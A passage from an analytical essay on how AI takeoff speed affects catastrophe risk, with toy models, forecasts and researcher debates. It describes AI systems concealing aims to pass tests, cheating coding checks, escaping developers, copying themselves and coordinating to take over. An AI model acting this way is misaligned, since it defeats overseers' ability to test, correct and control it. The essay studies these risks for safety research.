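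Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are selecting for usefulness. The same post compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally starts one, sales jump from nearly nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit wouldn't have missed such an easy gain. This seems right, and it makes the chimpanzee example weak evidence about AI. But it doesn't show that companies will find every easy gain early, especially in a field where they understand their own products poorly.

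Past technologies provide some evidence on the narrower question of how common discontinuities are. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that caused large and robust jumps. But it had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 38 isn't a base rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate one and got 24%. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought the starting estimate for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%, partly because AI doesn't seem to rely on entirely new physics as nuclear weapons did. These figures are for discontinuities, and a fast takeoff could happen without one, so its probability could be higher than 5% even if Shah is right.

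Yudkowsky also had an argument that doesn't depend on forerunners. Chip density used to double about every 18 months with human engineers doing the work. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect such minds to need another 18 months for the next doubling. Christiano would answer that minds twice as fast will come before minds a million times as fast. That is probably true, but it describes only the start of the acceleration and leaves open how long the rest would take.

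Christiano has been partly right since then. AI systems that were mediocre at AI research came first, and people noticed. But the economy hasn't changed as he described. AI companies are automating their own research while world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. If a takeoff began under these conditions, it would be more likely to count as fast by Christiano's own test.

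### Stated probabilities

Few people have estimated the probability of a fast takeoff, and their definitions differ. Christiano gave about 30% on his own test of world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave about 70% for a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense and about 85% on Christiano's test. His estimate was higher there because the test counts a takeoff as slow only if someone builds AI that can double the economy, companies want to use it that way, regulators let them, and no much stronger AI arrives in the four years this takes. Yudkowsky thought this combination so unlikely that he considered a fast takeoff on that test overdetermined.

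Davidson's estimates, from early 2023, are the most detailed. They assume that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100, and he warned that they weren't robust.

| Forecaster | What happens | Within | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output doubles with no complete four-year doubling first | One year | About 30% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | One year | About 85% |
| Kokotajlo | A fast takeoff in the ordinary sense | No fixed limit | About 70% |
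| Davidson | AI goes from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | Three months | About 10% |
| Davidson | The same | One year | About 25% |
| Davidson | AI goes from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | One year | About 10% |
| Davidson | AI goes from human level to far beyond it | One year | His best guess, if nobody slows it down |

The last row matters most for p. The takeoff proper comes after Davidson's three-year climb from 20% to 100%, although people often cite him as a gradualist because of that climb. He expected the takeoff to be short because companies would suddenly have an enormous amount of AI labour for research. In effect, he gave a fast takeoff better than even odds unless people chose to slow down.

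Davidson's figures also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. His median assumption was that training it would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. When he assumed a requirement 100,000 times smaller, his probability of a climb of less than a year rose from 25% to about 40%. Someone who now expects human-level AI sooner than he did in 2023 should probably also give such a climb a higher probability.

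### What the measurements of 2026 add

In 2021, forecasters had to guess how much AI would help with AI research, but companies now publish figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these figures. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. A summary with the same title from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

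Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for its R&D Automation Index. That is a reason for some caution about the index's level, but an error that stayed the same from month to month wouldn't explain the rise. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, which may seem inconsistent with a 26-fold increase in automation.

Simple arithmetic explains most of why the index can rise rapidly with little visible acceleration. Suppose a project needs all its parts, AI does 26% of the work instantly, and people do the remaining 74% as before. The project then finishes about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Automation would have to reach 50% to double the speed and 90% to multiply it by ten. The last few per cent would add the most speed, but they are probably the hardest to automate. We should therefore expect this pattern at this stage, whether or not a fast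 takeoff is coming.

The broader measures of capability look steady. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If AI had already made research several times faster, a larger change would be likely by now. But the models available in September came partly from research done before most of the rise in automation, so any effect could show up in the index later.

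Cunningham and colleagues used the same index to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They find that it can if each extra point of capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At exactly 15%, capabilities could keep rising at a steady rate with no more people or chips. At 9%, progress would slow if companies stopped adding them, so the steady trend in Epoch's index probably depends on very fast growth in investment.

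The 9% is a rough calculation based on reported gains among engineers, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the return has been increasing recently, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is decent evidence that an intelligence explosion hadn't begun by September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because the return could pass 15% before the index shows anything unusual. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes this point in general terms and adds that companies that learn from one another's improvements could together be past the threshold even if none is past it alone.

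Chan and colleagues' argument concerns what happens after AI research is fully automated. Dong Jing reports their main numbers in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If similar returns held after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

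In the simple model with a first doubling of six months, a tenfold speed-up takes about 19 months at r = 1.9 but about 50 months at r = 1.2. The year and a half therefore fits the top of that range, or a first doubling shorter than six months. The historical values of r may also be too high for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have so far depended on continued growth in computing power. If researchers found these algorithms partly because they had more chips each year, the same effort with a fixed number of chips would find fewer.

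Chan and colleagues accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Axios. Their paper matters for estimating the probability of a fast takeoff partly because of who signed it. In 2008 the people who took an intelligence explosion seriously were mostly outside the companies and universities that built AI. The signatories of this paper include senior researchers at two of the leading AI companies, who can see internal results that outsiders can't. Those companies benefit if people believe their products are about to become extremely powerful, but the signatories acted in a personal capacity and asked for more government control over their own industry.

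### A range for p

There is no way to calculate a single probability from these considerations, but a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 seems reasonable for the chance that AI goes from human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

The lower end is reasonable for someone who expects a chip shortage to keep limiting experiments, thinks the historical estimates of r are too high, and sees a fair chance that companies or governments will deliberately slow progress. Going much below 0.2 would require real confidence in at least one of these views. That confidence is hard to justify because most estimates of r are above 1, the loop has been getting stronger, and a takeoff can be fast even without self-sustaining acceleration.

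The upper end of the range fits someone who agrees with Davidson about the period after AI reaches human level and doubts that anyone will slow down. Someone who gives a probability far above 0.7 must be fairly sure that an untested feedback loop will continue well past human level before anything obstructs it, even though the best current estimate still puts the loop below the point where it sustains itself.

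The illustrative value of 0.3 is in the lower half of this range. At the top of the range, fast takeoffs account for most of the danger even if they are only half as deadly as gradual ones.

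## Why losing the chance to learn by trial and error raises the danger

The case for a high f is that a fast takeoff would cut short the loop of trial and repair that the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The first AI system far more capable than people will probably have serious alignment flaws when its developers first build it.
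2. Developers find most flaws by running a system, and each round of testing and repair takes time.
3. In a fast takeoff, the system becomes powerful enough to take over after very few rounds.
4. Nobody can repair a system that has taken over.
5. So a fast takeoff will probably end in catastrophe.

The argument holds even if alignment is possible. Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the field, has written that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He worries that they have to work without one, against a deadline, and that nobody would survive the first serious mistake.

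### Counting the cycles

Suppose a new AI system has ten flaws, any one of which would be fatal once the system could take over. In each cycle of testing and repair, developers have a 30% chance of finding and fixing any given flaw. A flaw then survives N cycles with probability 0.7^N, and the chance that all ten are gone is

(1 − 0.7^N)^10

| Cycles | Chance that no fatal flaw remains | Chance that at least one remains |
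|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 7 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

After three cycles, developers have fixed about two thirds of the flaws, but the system is almost certainly still deadly because one remaining flaw is enough to make it so. Most of the drop in risk comes between the fifth and tenth cycles. The chance that a flaw remains is 84% after five cycles and 18% after 11, close to f = 0.8 and s = 0.2 in the running example. In this model, having about twice as many opportunities to fix flaws would account for the whole difference in risk between fast and slow takeoff.

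If each cycle of testing a system, working out what went wrong, retraining it and testing it again takes two months, a ten-month takeoff allows five cycles and a 20-month takeoff allows ten. A one-day takeoff and a one-month takeoff are equally bad because neither allows a full cycle. Stretching a one-month takeoff to four months would achieve almost nothing, while stretching a ten-month takeoff to 20 months would raise the chance of a sound system from 16% to 75%.

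These results depend on the ten flaws being independent. If all ten had a single cause, so that one repair removed them all, five cycles would give an 83% chance of a sound system instead of 16%. The model also assumes that repairs never introduce new flaws, which is optimistic because software repairs sometimes do.

A more important assumption is that the count starts at zero when the takeoff begins. Developers have been testing and repairing weaker AI systems for years. If those systems already show the flaws that matter, and the repairs still hold in much more capable ones, even a one-day takeoff could begin with a sound system. So f depends both on how much people can learn beforehand and on how long the takeoff lasts.

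### Flaws that testing doesn't reveal

The 30% chance per cycle assumes that a test can reveal every flaw. Wentworth gives several reasons to doubt this. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before. He thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. This training fixes some problems, but it also favours mistakes that the raters regularly overlook.

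People may also not know what to test for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works, and its owner shares it online without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. An AI could suggest the right question, but people would then have to judge its answer. A medieval lord whose adviser warned him that a heap of dung, charcoal and brimstone was about to become an explosive could not easily check the claim, especially if another adviser told him that the heap was a device for seeing distant armies.

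If a system has even one fatal flaw of this kind, the number of cycles makes no difference. Let q be the probability that it does. The chance of a sound system becomes

(1 − q)(1 − 0.7^N)^10

The table compares a fast takeoff that allows five cycles with a gradual one that allows ten, keeping p at 0.3.

| q | Chance of catastrophe after 5 cycles (f) | Chance of catastrophe after 10 cycles (s) | f/s | Risk share |
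|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 25% | 3.4 | 59% |
| 0.16 | 87% | 37% | 2.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 62% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |

Hidden alignment flaws raise the danger of a gradual takeoff much more than that of a fast one. A 16% chance of such a flaw is enough to reduce fast takeoffs' share of the total danger to 50%. Anyone who argues that most of the danger comes from fast takeoffs has to believe both that alignment flaws are serious and that people would find nearly all of them if they had more time.

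Wentworth accepts this consequence and says he doesn't much care about takeoff speeds. His favourite example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air from outside into the rest of the house. Buyers gave one such model 4.7 stars out of five, and none of the reviews he read mentioned the problem. Christiano thought he was exaggerating. After a long argument they agreed that, on paper, a single-hose model is about 40% less efficient than a two-hose model.

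The example supports both sides of the argument, because American energy regulators had noticed the problem, and their ratings take the incoming air into account. Engineers who understood the machine could see the flaw even though customers couldn't. Time alone doesn't give people that understanding, but those who have longer to study a kind of AI may come to understand it well enough to know where to look for flaws.

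Wentworth and Tom Davidson have debated this. Wentworth imagined a team that could eventually find 80% of a system's problems. The team finds half of these in the first week, a quarter in the next two weeks, an eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. After about two years, it has found nearly everything it will ever find. The other 20% remain because nobody on the team would think to ask the right question.

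Davidson replied that extra time is valuable as long as there is some chance that none of the remaining problems is fatal. Wentworth thought it would take a miracle for none of them to be fatal, but that depends on how many remain and how likely each is to be fatal. If ten remain and each has a 2% chance of being fatal, there is an 82% chance that none is. If each has a 30% chance, that falls to 3%. Wentworth expects the chance for each problem to be closer to 30%, because a powerful AI trained to produce results that look good will exploit whatever its overseers can't see. That seems plausible for a system far beyond human ability, but less so for one slightly beyond it.

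He also qualifies his claim. He thinks extra time adds little if people spend it running AI systems and watching for trouble. If they spend it developing mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside the systems, they could eventually find every flaw. This work can start before the takeoff, but it takes years.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) makes the most direct attempt to put numbers on Wentworth's list. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that runs as thousands of cooperating copies. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. They watch it closely and try to improve it step by step until it is corrigible in all circumstances. Harms gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the plan, deception 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility is 70%. Treating these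 as independent, he gets about an 11% chance of success.

He calls this thinking out loud, and he considers the plan reckless. Still, removing the risk of a sudden jump would raise his estimate of the chance of success only from 11% to 15%. If a jump were certain to be fatal, f would be 1 and s would be 0.85, a ratio of about 1.2. So someone with his views should be very worried about fast takeoffs but has little reason to put them first.

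A commenter replying to Harms objects that even 11% assumes too much. Training can reward an AI for writing as though it had searched its own mind for bad intentions, but developers can't easily check that it did. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A pupil who answers enough varied questions correctly, with the teacher out of the room, probably understands algebra, though certainty is impossible. But a pupil has much less reason to fake an understanding of algebra than a misaligned AI has to fake good intentions, which seriously weakens the comparison.

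### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He accepts that people can learn a great deal before then from weaker systems that can't kill them. But they can't learn from a failure of the critical try itself, and he thinks most of the danger comes from that. If people could go back four years after each disaster and try again, he would expect them to solve the problem within a century.

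Yudkowsky also doubts that people will learn what they need to know from weaker systems. An AI can't conceal its aims from its developers until it is capable enough to try, so concealment appears fairly late. Suppose all the alignment problems of superintelligence are listed in the order they first appear, and concealment comes about halfway through. Then around half of the problems appear only in systems that may already be hiding them. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess by someone who knows nothing else about the order, and it isn't worth much more than that. But he has a sound underlying point, which is that some problems probably appear only in capable systems. A fast takeoff leaves the least time between their appearance and the critical try.

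In 2022, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a reason why the lessons of weaker systems might all fail at about the same time. In an event he called a "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities begin to work well far outside the situations in which it was trained, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not extend nearly as far. Mistaken beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, so very different routes lead to similar general competence. Mistaken goals are not corrected in the same way, so an AI can keep one while it becomes better at everything else.

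Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced minds that can build rockets but don't care about leaving as many descendants as possible. For most of human history this hardly mattered, because the things people wanted, such as food and sex, led to descendants anyway. The gap became obvious only after people's abilities had given them new options, such as contraception.

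Unlike evolution, AI developers can check what goals their systems have and correct them. Language models also start by training on human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says this produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". That answers an older worry that nobody would know how to teach an AI what people value, but it is a weaker answer to Soares, because an AI could understand human values very well without pursuing them.

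Much of the danger of a sharp left turn also comes from its suddenness. If an AI's abilities spread into new areas over several years, developers would probably see its good behaviour begin to fail in some of those areas while they could still retrain it, but they would not if the spread happened within a week.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that the need to get something right the first time isn't frightening in itself. Someone who takes a sip from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, they couldn't learn from the mistake. They drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult technical projects on the first attempt. They landed on the Moon by first working on enough similar but less dangerous problems to be fairly confident that the landing would go well.

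For Carlsmith, the central question is whether people can learn enough about AI from cases where failure is survivable. They might catch an AI trying and failing to take over, or run experiments on systems too weak to do serious harm. But a misaligned AI, unlike a lunar module, might try to pass its tests. Carlsmith thinks this possibility is especially important, but leaves open how likely it is.

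He also points out that a critical try can go well without anyone having solved the problem, because AI systems might not develop hidden aims under ordinary training. People would then have taken an enormous gamble and won it without needing any particular skill.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time AI systems hold a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, the systems would fail if they tried to take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the systems don't try. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could hold such an advantage, some of which depend more on takeoff speed than others.

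| Kind | Who could end human control | What would have to happen | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from the others | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents able to work together | They all try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and limit their ability to coordinate |
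| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a short time, without coordinating | They all make that choice within that time | Hardest to avoid, because limiting coordination isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power over a longer time, without coordinating | They all make that choice at some point in that time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

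Unilateral AI takeover depends most directly on speed. An AI that can copy and improve itself faster than everyone else can respond might become too powerful for the whole world to defend against. Carlsmith calls this a core reason why certain intelligence explosions are so frightening. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. That seems much more realistic if takeoff is slow enough for several systems to keep pace with one another.

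In a gradual takeoff, people might protect themselves by using AI agents to guard against other AI agents. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose behaviour nobody understands may require another AI. The guards and the agents they guard against would then be powerful enough to take over if they cooperated. A gradual takeoff could therefore replace one kind of critical try with another. The new kind is probably less dangerous, since many agents would have to be misaligned and willing to work together, though systems trained in similar ways might well share the same flaws.

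Agents could also end human control without agreeing to act together. In Carlsmith's example, an AI escapes from its developers and starts to copy itself in one country, and then an unrelated AI does the same in another. People may have recovered from the first escape if the second comes six months later, but may not have if it comes a few days later. Many agents could seize power at about the same time in response to a war, a natural disaster, or another agent's attempt.

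A fast takeoff makes this worse even if the agents never become more likely to misbehave. People still need about as long to detect an escaped agent and shut it down, but events that would have taken years happen within weeks. Escapes that would have come one at a time in a gradual takeoff could therefore overlap.

There may also be no single critical moment. Carlsmith notes that the probability of a takeover attempt succeeding may rise gradually from one AI system to the next. Developers might make several critical tries without knowing that any of them was critical.

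### Irreversibility and new flaws

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, not fast takeoff, and Wentworth agreed. The reader argued that in the most extreme fast takeoff, people have to solve alignment without any rounds of trial and error. In a gradual takeoff they get more rounds, but if rival developers keep pushing ahead, they still face a deadline they may miss.

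Speed is dangerous because it reduces the number of attempts people get before a mistake becomes permanent. People could survive a very fast takeoff if they could always undo its results, and a gradual one could be fatal if they needed more attempts than they had. Yudkowsky also treats limited time and limited attempts as separate problems. He thinks humanity would face a serious threat by historical standards if it had a time limit but unlimited safe retries, or if it had no time limit but only one critical try.

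The same reader pointed out that a gradual takeoff is also difficult because the problem developers are working on changes each cycle as AI systems become more capable. To include this in the toy model, suppose each cycle adds one new fatal flaw, while developers still have a 30% chance of fixing each existing one. The original ten flaws eventually disappear, but developers have had little time to find the newest ones. Just before each new flaw arrives, the chance that none remains settles at about 4%, no matter how long the process continues.

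If a new flaw arrives only every fourth cycle, that chance settles at about 70%. Extra years therefore help little if capabilities rise a lot between repairs. More cycles for each increase in capability do help, and a slower takeoff normally provides them. But a company that releases systems faster than it can repair them could waste most of the benefit.

AI could also shorten the cycles. If AI systems do the testing and repair, and that work speeds up as much as capabilities research does, a fast takeoff might include nearly as many cycles as a gradual one. Wentworth doubts this would help in time. He expects AI to become good at alignment research around when it becomes good at AI research in general, and by then the takeoff would already have begun.

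Davidson replied that AI able to do half of both kinds of work could help before then, even though it would bring the takeoff forward. Davidson also replied that a leading project could choose to spend its AI labour on safety. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that people can trust AI to find the flaws in other AI. Checking whether that trust is justified takes human time, which doesn't shrink when the AI gets faster.

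### Iteration on current models

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes deliberately using trial and error to align models. Developers train a model, then look for signs of misalignment with many largely independent methods. They examine its internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, and keep monitoring it after release. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. Anthropic hopes that this process will soon produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model will very probably be aligned.

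Anthropic, for example, found in testing that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tasks by satisfying the automatic check without properly solving the problem. It partly corrected this by changing the training. Anthropic also reported that it knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. That claim applied to the models of early 2025, the company had an obvious interest in making it, and it could not take account of flaws that nobody had found. It is still some evidence, because developers who looked for flaws found them, understood them reasonably well and made them less severe.

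Anthropic acknowledges that each round of retraining and retesting weakens the tests. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may select one that can evade the tests. The company thinks this could happen after a handful of rounds if developers have only two or three testing methods and some bad luck, but that thousands of rounds might do little harm if they have a full set of excellent methods.

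The danger depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose an aligned model always passes testing and a misaligned one passes 2% of the time. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, developers need about five attempts on average to get a pass, and 7% of the models that pass are misaligned. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, they need about 34 attempts, and 66% of the models that pass are misaligned. Developers should therefore be more suspicious of a pass that follows many failures, but in a fast takeoff they would be under great pressure to accept it.

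Some researchers have become much less worried. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

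Estimates like these are hard to reconcile with f = 0.8. If the total probability is 8% and p is 0.3, f can't be more than 27%, even if gradual takeoffs carry no risk. To keep f at 0.8, p would have to be 10% or less. Dalrymple was estimating extinction, so the limit on f would be higher for a definition of catastrophe that includes permanent loss of control. The estimates also come from only two researchers, and a reporter is more likely to write about people who have changed their minds.

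Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that new models need too much capital, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been extremely smooth. This argument that a fast takeoff won't happen gives no reason to think people would survive one. Someone who accepts it should therefore lower their estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is (p) but leave their estimate of how dangerous it would be (f) roughly unchanged.

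Researchers who are now developing safety methods by trial and error are careful about how far their results extend. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is how to oversee systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well present methods will work for that. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI has worked better than he expected, but he still thinks many things will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

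Anthropic similarly limits its own proposal, which it designed for systems at about the level of a human expert. Beyond that level, it expects existing methods to align models less reliably, and it thinks a model might find ways around the tests that no human tester would have imagined. The company hopes that human-level AI will by then have done much of the research needed to replace those methods.

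That plan needs enough time between human-level AI and far more capable AI for the earlier systems to do the research and for people to check the results. In a gradual takeoff, developers could run the loop on a system slightly more capable than people, then on a slightly better one, and see where their tests began to fail. In a takeoff of a few weeks, they would have good results from systems they could still check but almost none from the system that could take over.

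## Whether warnings lead to correction

Developers can learn from tests that the public never hears about. Governments, investors and voters mostly can't, yet they also have a say in how fast AI companies move. A warning shot, which is a harmful but survivable incident that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible, might change their minds. A gradual takeoff would probably bring several. A takeoff that lasted a week might bring none, or one that nobody had time to act on. That is a second reason to think f is much higher than s, but it holds only if people change course after a warning.

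### Faults that customers notice

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the danger becomes obvious early only if takeoff is gradual. He had come to think that companies would adopt simple versions of several alignment research ideas without any prompting. For example, they would use the AI they already had to help people judge a new system's answers.

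Wentworth agreed that problems would appear early but doubted that they would make the danger obvious. A company loses money when a fault annoys customers, so it keeps changing its product until the complaints stop. It has no financial reason to fix faults that nobody notices, so those remain.

Shlegeris thought people would notice more than this. Most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's newsfeed maximized clicks in a way its users disliked, and they knew this largely from using the site. He also expected small AI catastrophes to persuade people. Many had become more worried about AI over the previous five years just from seeing how capable it was getting.

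Wentworth thought Facebook's newsfeed supported his argument. Users complained about the clicks, so Facebook changed what it measured. Echo chambers lasted longer because each user liked their own feed, but other people could see the harm and put pressure on the company. Wentworth worried instead about faults that nobody noticed, or that nobody traced back to the newsfeed. He had no widely recognised example of such a fault, and said this was to be expected.

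That makes Wentworth's argument hard to test. It also concerns faults that leave customers satisfied, but some AI failures hurt people who never bought the product. If an AI breaks into another company's servers, the victim has strong reason to investigate and complain. His argument is therefore strong for slow, diffuse harms and for an AI that deliberately conceals its aims, but weaker for the incidents most people call warning shots.

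Another commenter argued that noticing a danger doesn't produce a solution. If the necessary research takes a year longer than the takeoff, people fail however long the takeoff lasts. Everyone with enough computing power to build a dangerous AI also has to understand the solution and apply it. That may be slow, since scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, even though neither theory threatened anyone's revenue.

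### Smoke, Covid and gain-of-function research

The best-known case against waiting for a warning is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts from a psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

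Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People leave when they hear it because they know that everyone else has heard it too and that leaving won't embarrass them.

He argued that nothing will do this for advanced AI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. When a computer beat the best human Go players, some people saw progress towards general intelligence, but others could reply that Go was easier than expected. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can miss the signs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people who wait for certainty will at best act too late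 to help much, and on average will "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

The essay is about whether people will agree that human-level AI is close, not whether they will respond to harm. Someone with no opinion about when human-level AI will arrive can still see that a break-in is bad. But part of the argument also applies to harm, because people who agree that something went wrong can disagree about what it means. One reader suggested a partial remedy. People obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so society might be able to practise a response to a fairly arbitrary AI milestone and carry it out without first agreeing on what the milestone meant.

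Yudkowsky made a related point about Covid in an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably freaking out. Yudkowsky replied that Covid had come in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators had kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. People were reacting, he said, but the measures he thought the danger called for weren't even being discussed.

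He expected something similar inside AI companies. If an early system avoided actions its operators would object to, they might simply be pleased, when they ought to ask why it was avoiding those actions. If they did become alarmed and stop, he expected that they couldn't fix the problem and that another developer would go ahead anyway.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run that had gone badly. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on making governments sensible about biological risks. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Much of it is publicly funded, and few people have a stake in it. Even after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, he thought these efforts had achieved approximately nothing. AI has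 enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is much more abstract. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to respond well to an AI warning needs to explain why sensible advisers would be more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Readers replied that governments had acted on other threats, sometimes before any disaster. They cited the year 2000 computer bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. A reader in Britain reported finding it easy to influence pandemic policy. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is a much harder problem than these, and quoted Yudkowsky on how it differs from nuclear weapons. In Yudkowsky's comparison, AI is like a bomb that produces more and more gold as its owner turns it up, until at some unknown setting it ignites the atmosphere.

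Covid is only one case, and Soares may have judged it too soon. According to one reply, activists outside his circle consider six to ten years normal for passing major legislation, with many failures along the way. By that standard, the failure to get much done by 2022 is weak evidence about what governments do eventually. But a process that takes six to ten years would finish in time only if takeoff were very gradual.

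### How pessimism about warnings changes the risk share

Yudkowsky and Soares are very worried about AI, but their view of warnings makes it harder to argue that most of the danger lies in fast takeoffs, because a gradual takeoff loses one of its main advantages if people ignore warnings.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that any takeoff has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody changes course, and that correction in time lowers this to 10%. Fast takeoffs allow no correction, so f is 0.8. Call c the chance that warnings lead to correction in time during a gradual takeoff. Then

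s = 0.8(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.8 − 0.7c

With p at 0.3, the risk share depends on c as follows:

| Chance that warnings lead to correction (c) | Chance of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff (s) | Risk share of fast takeoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 43% |
| 0.65 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.86 | 20% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 77% |

The running example's s of 0.2 requires warnings to work in about 86% of gradual takeoffs. Warnings would have to work in about 65% for fast takeoffs to make up more than half the danger. Soares would put c far below either figure. But the example attributes the whole gap between f and s to warnings. If private testing by developers explains much of it, c could be lower and fast takeoffs would still make up more than half the danger.

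The early-work version of the argument also relies on concern spreading during a gradual takeoff. If warnings don't make more people concerned, gradual takeoffs will be neglected too, and an extra researcher will have less reason to focus on fast ones.

Expecting warnings can also itself be dangerous. In one online exchange, a researcher imagined a company called OpenSoft that has built a much larger AI than any before it. Critics say the system may already be deceptive and able to take over the world. OpenSoft replies that progress is gradual, that no warning shot has occurred, and that any alignment problem will therefore be harmless, so it releases the system. The other participant thought such a decision quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, because earlier increases in scale had never produced a jump of that size. His reasoning is sound if takeoffs are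 gradual, but OpenSoft would also see no warning shot just before a disastrous fast takeoff.

### The incidents of 2026

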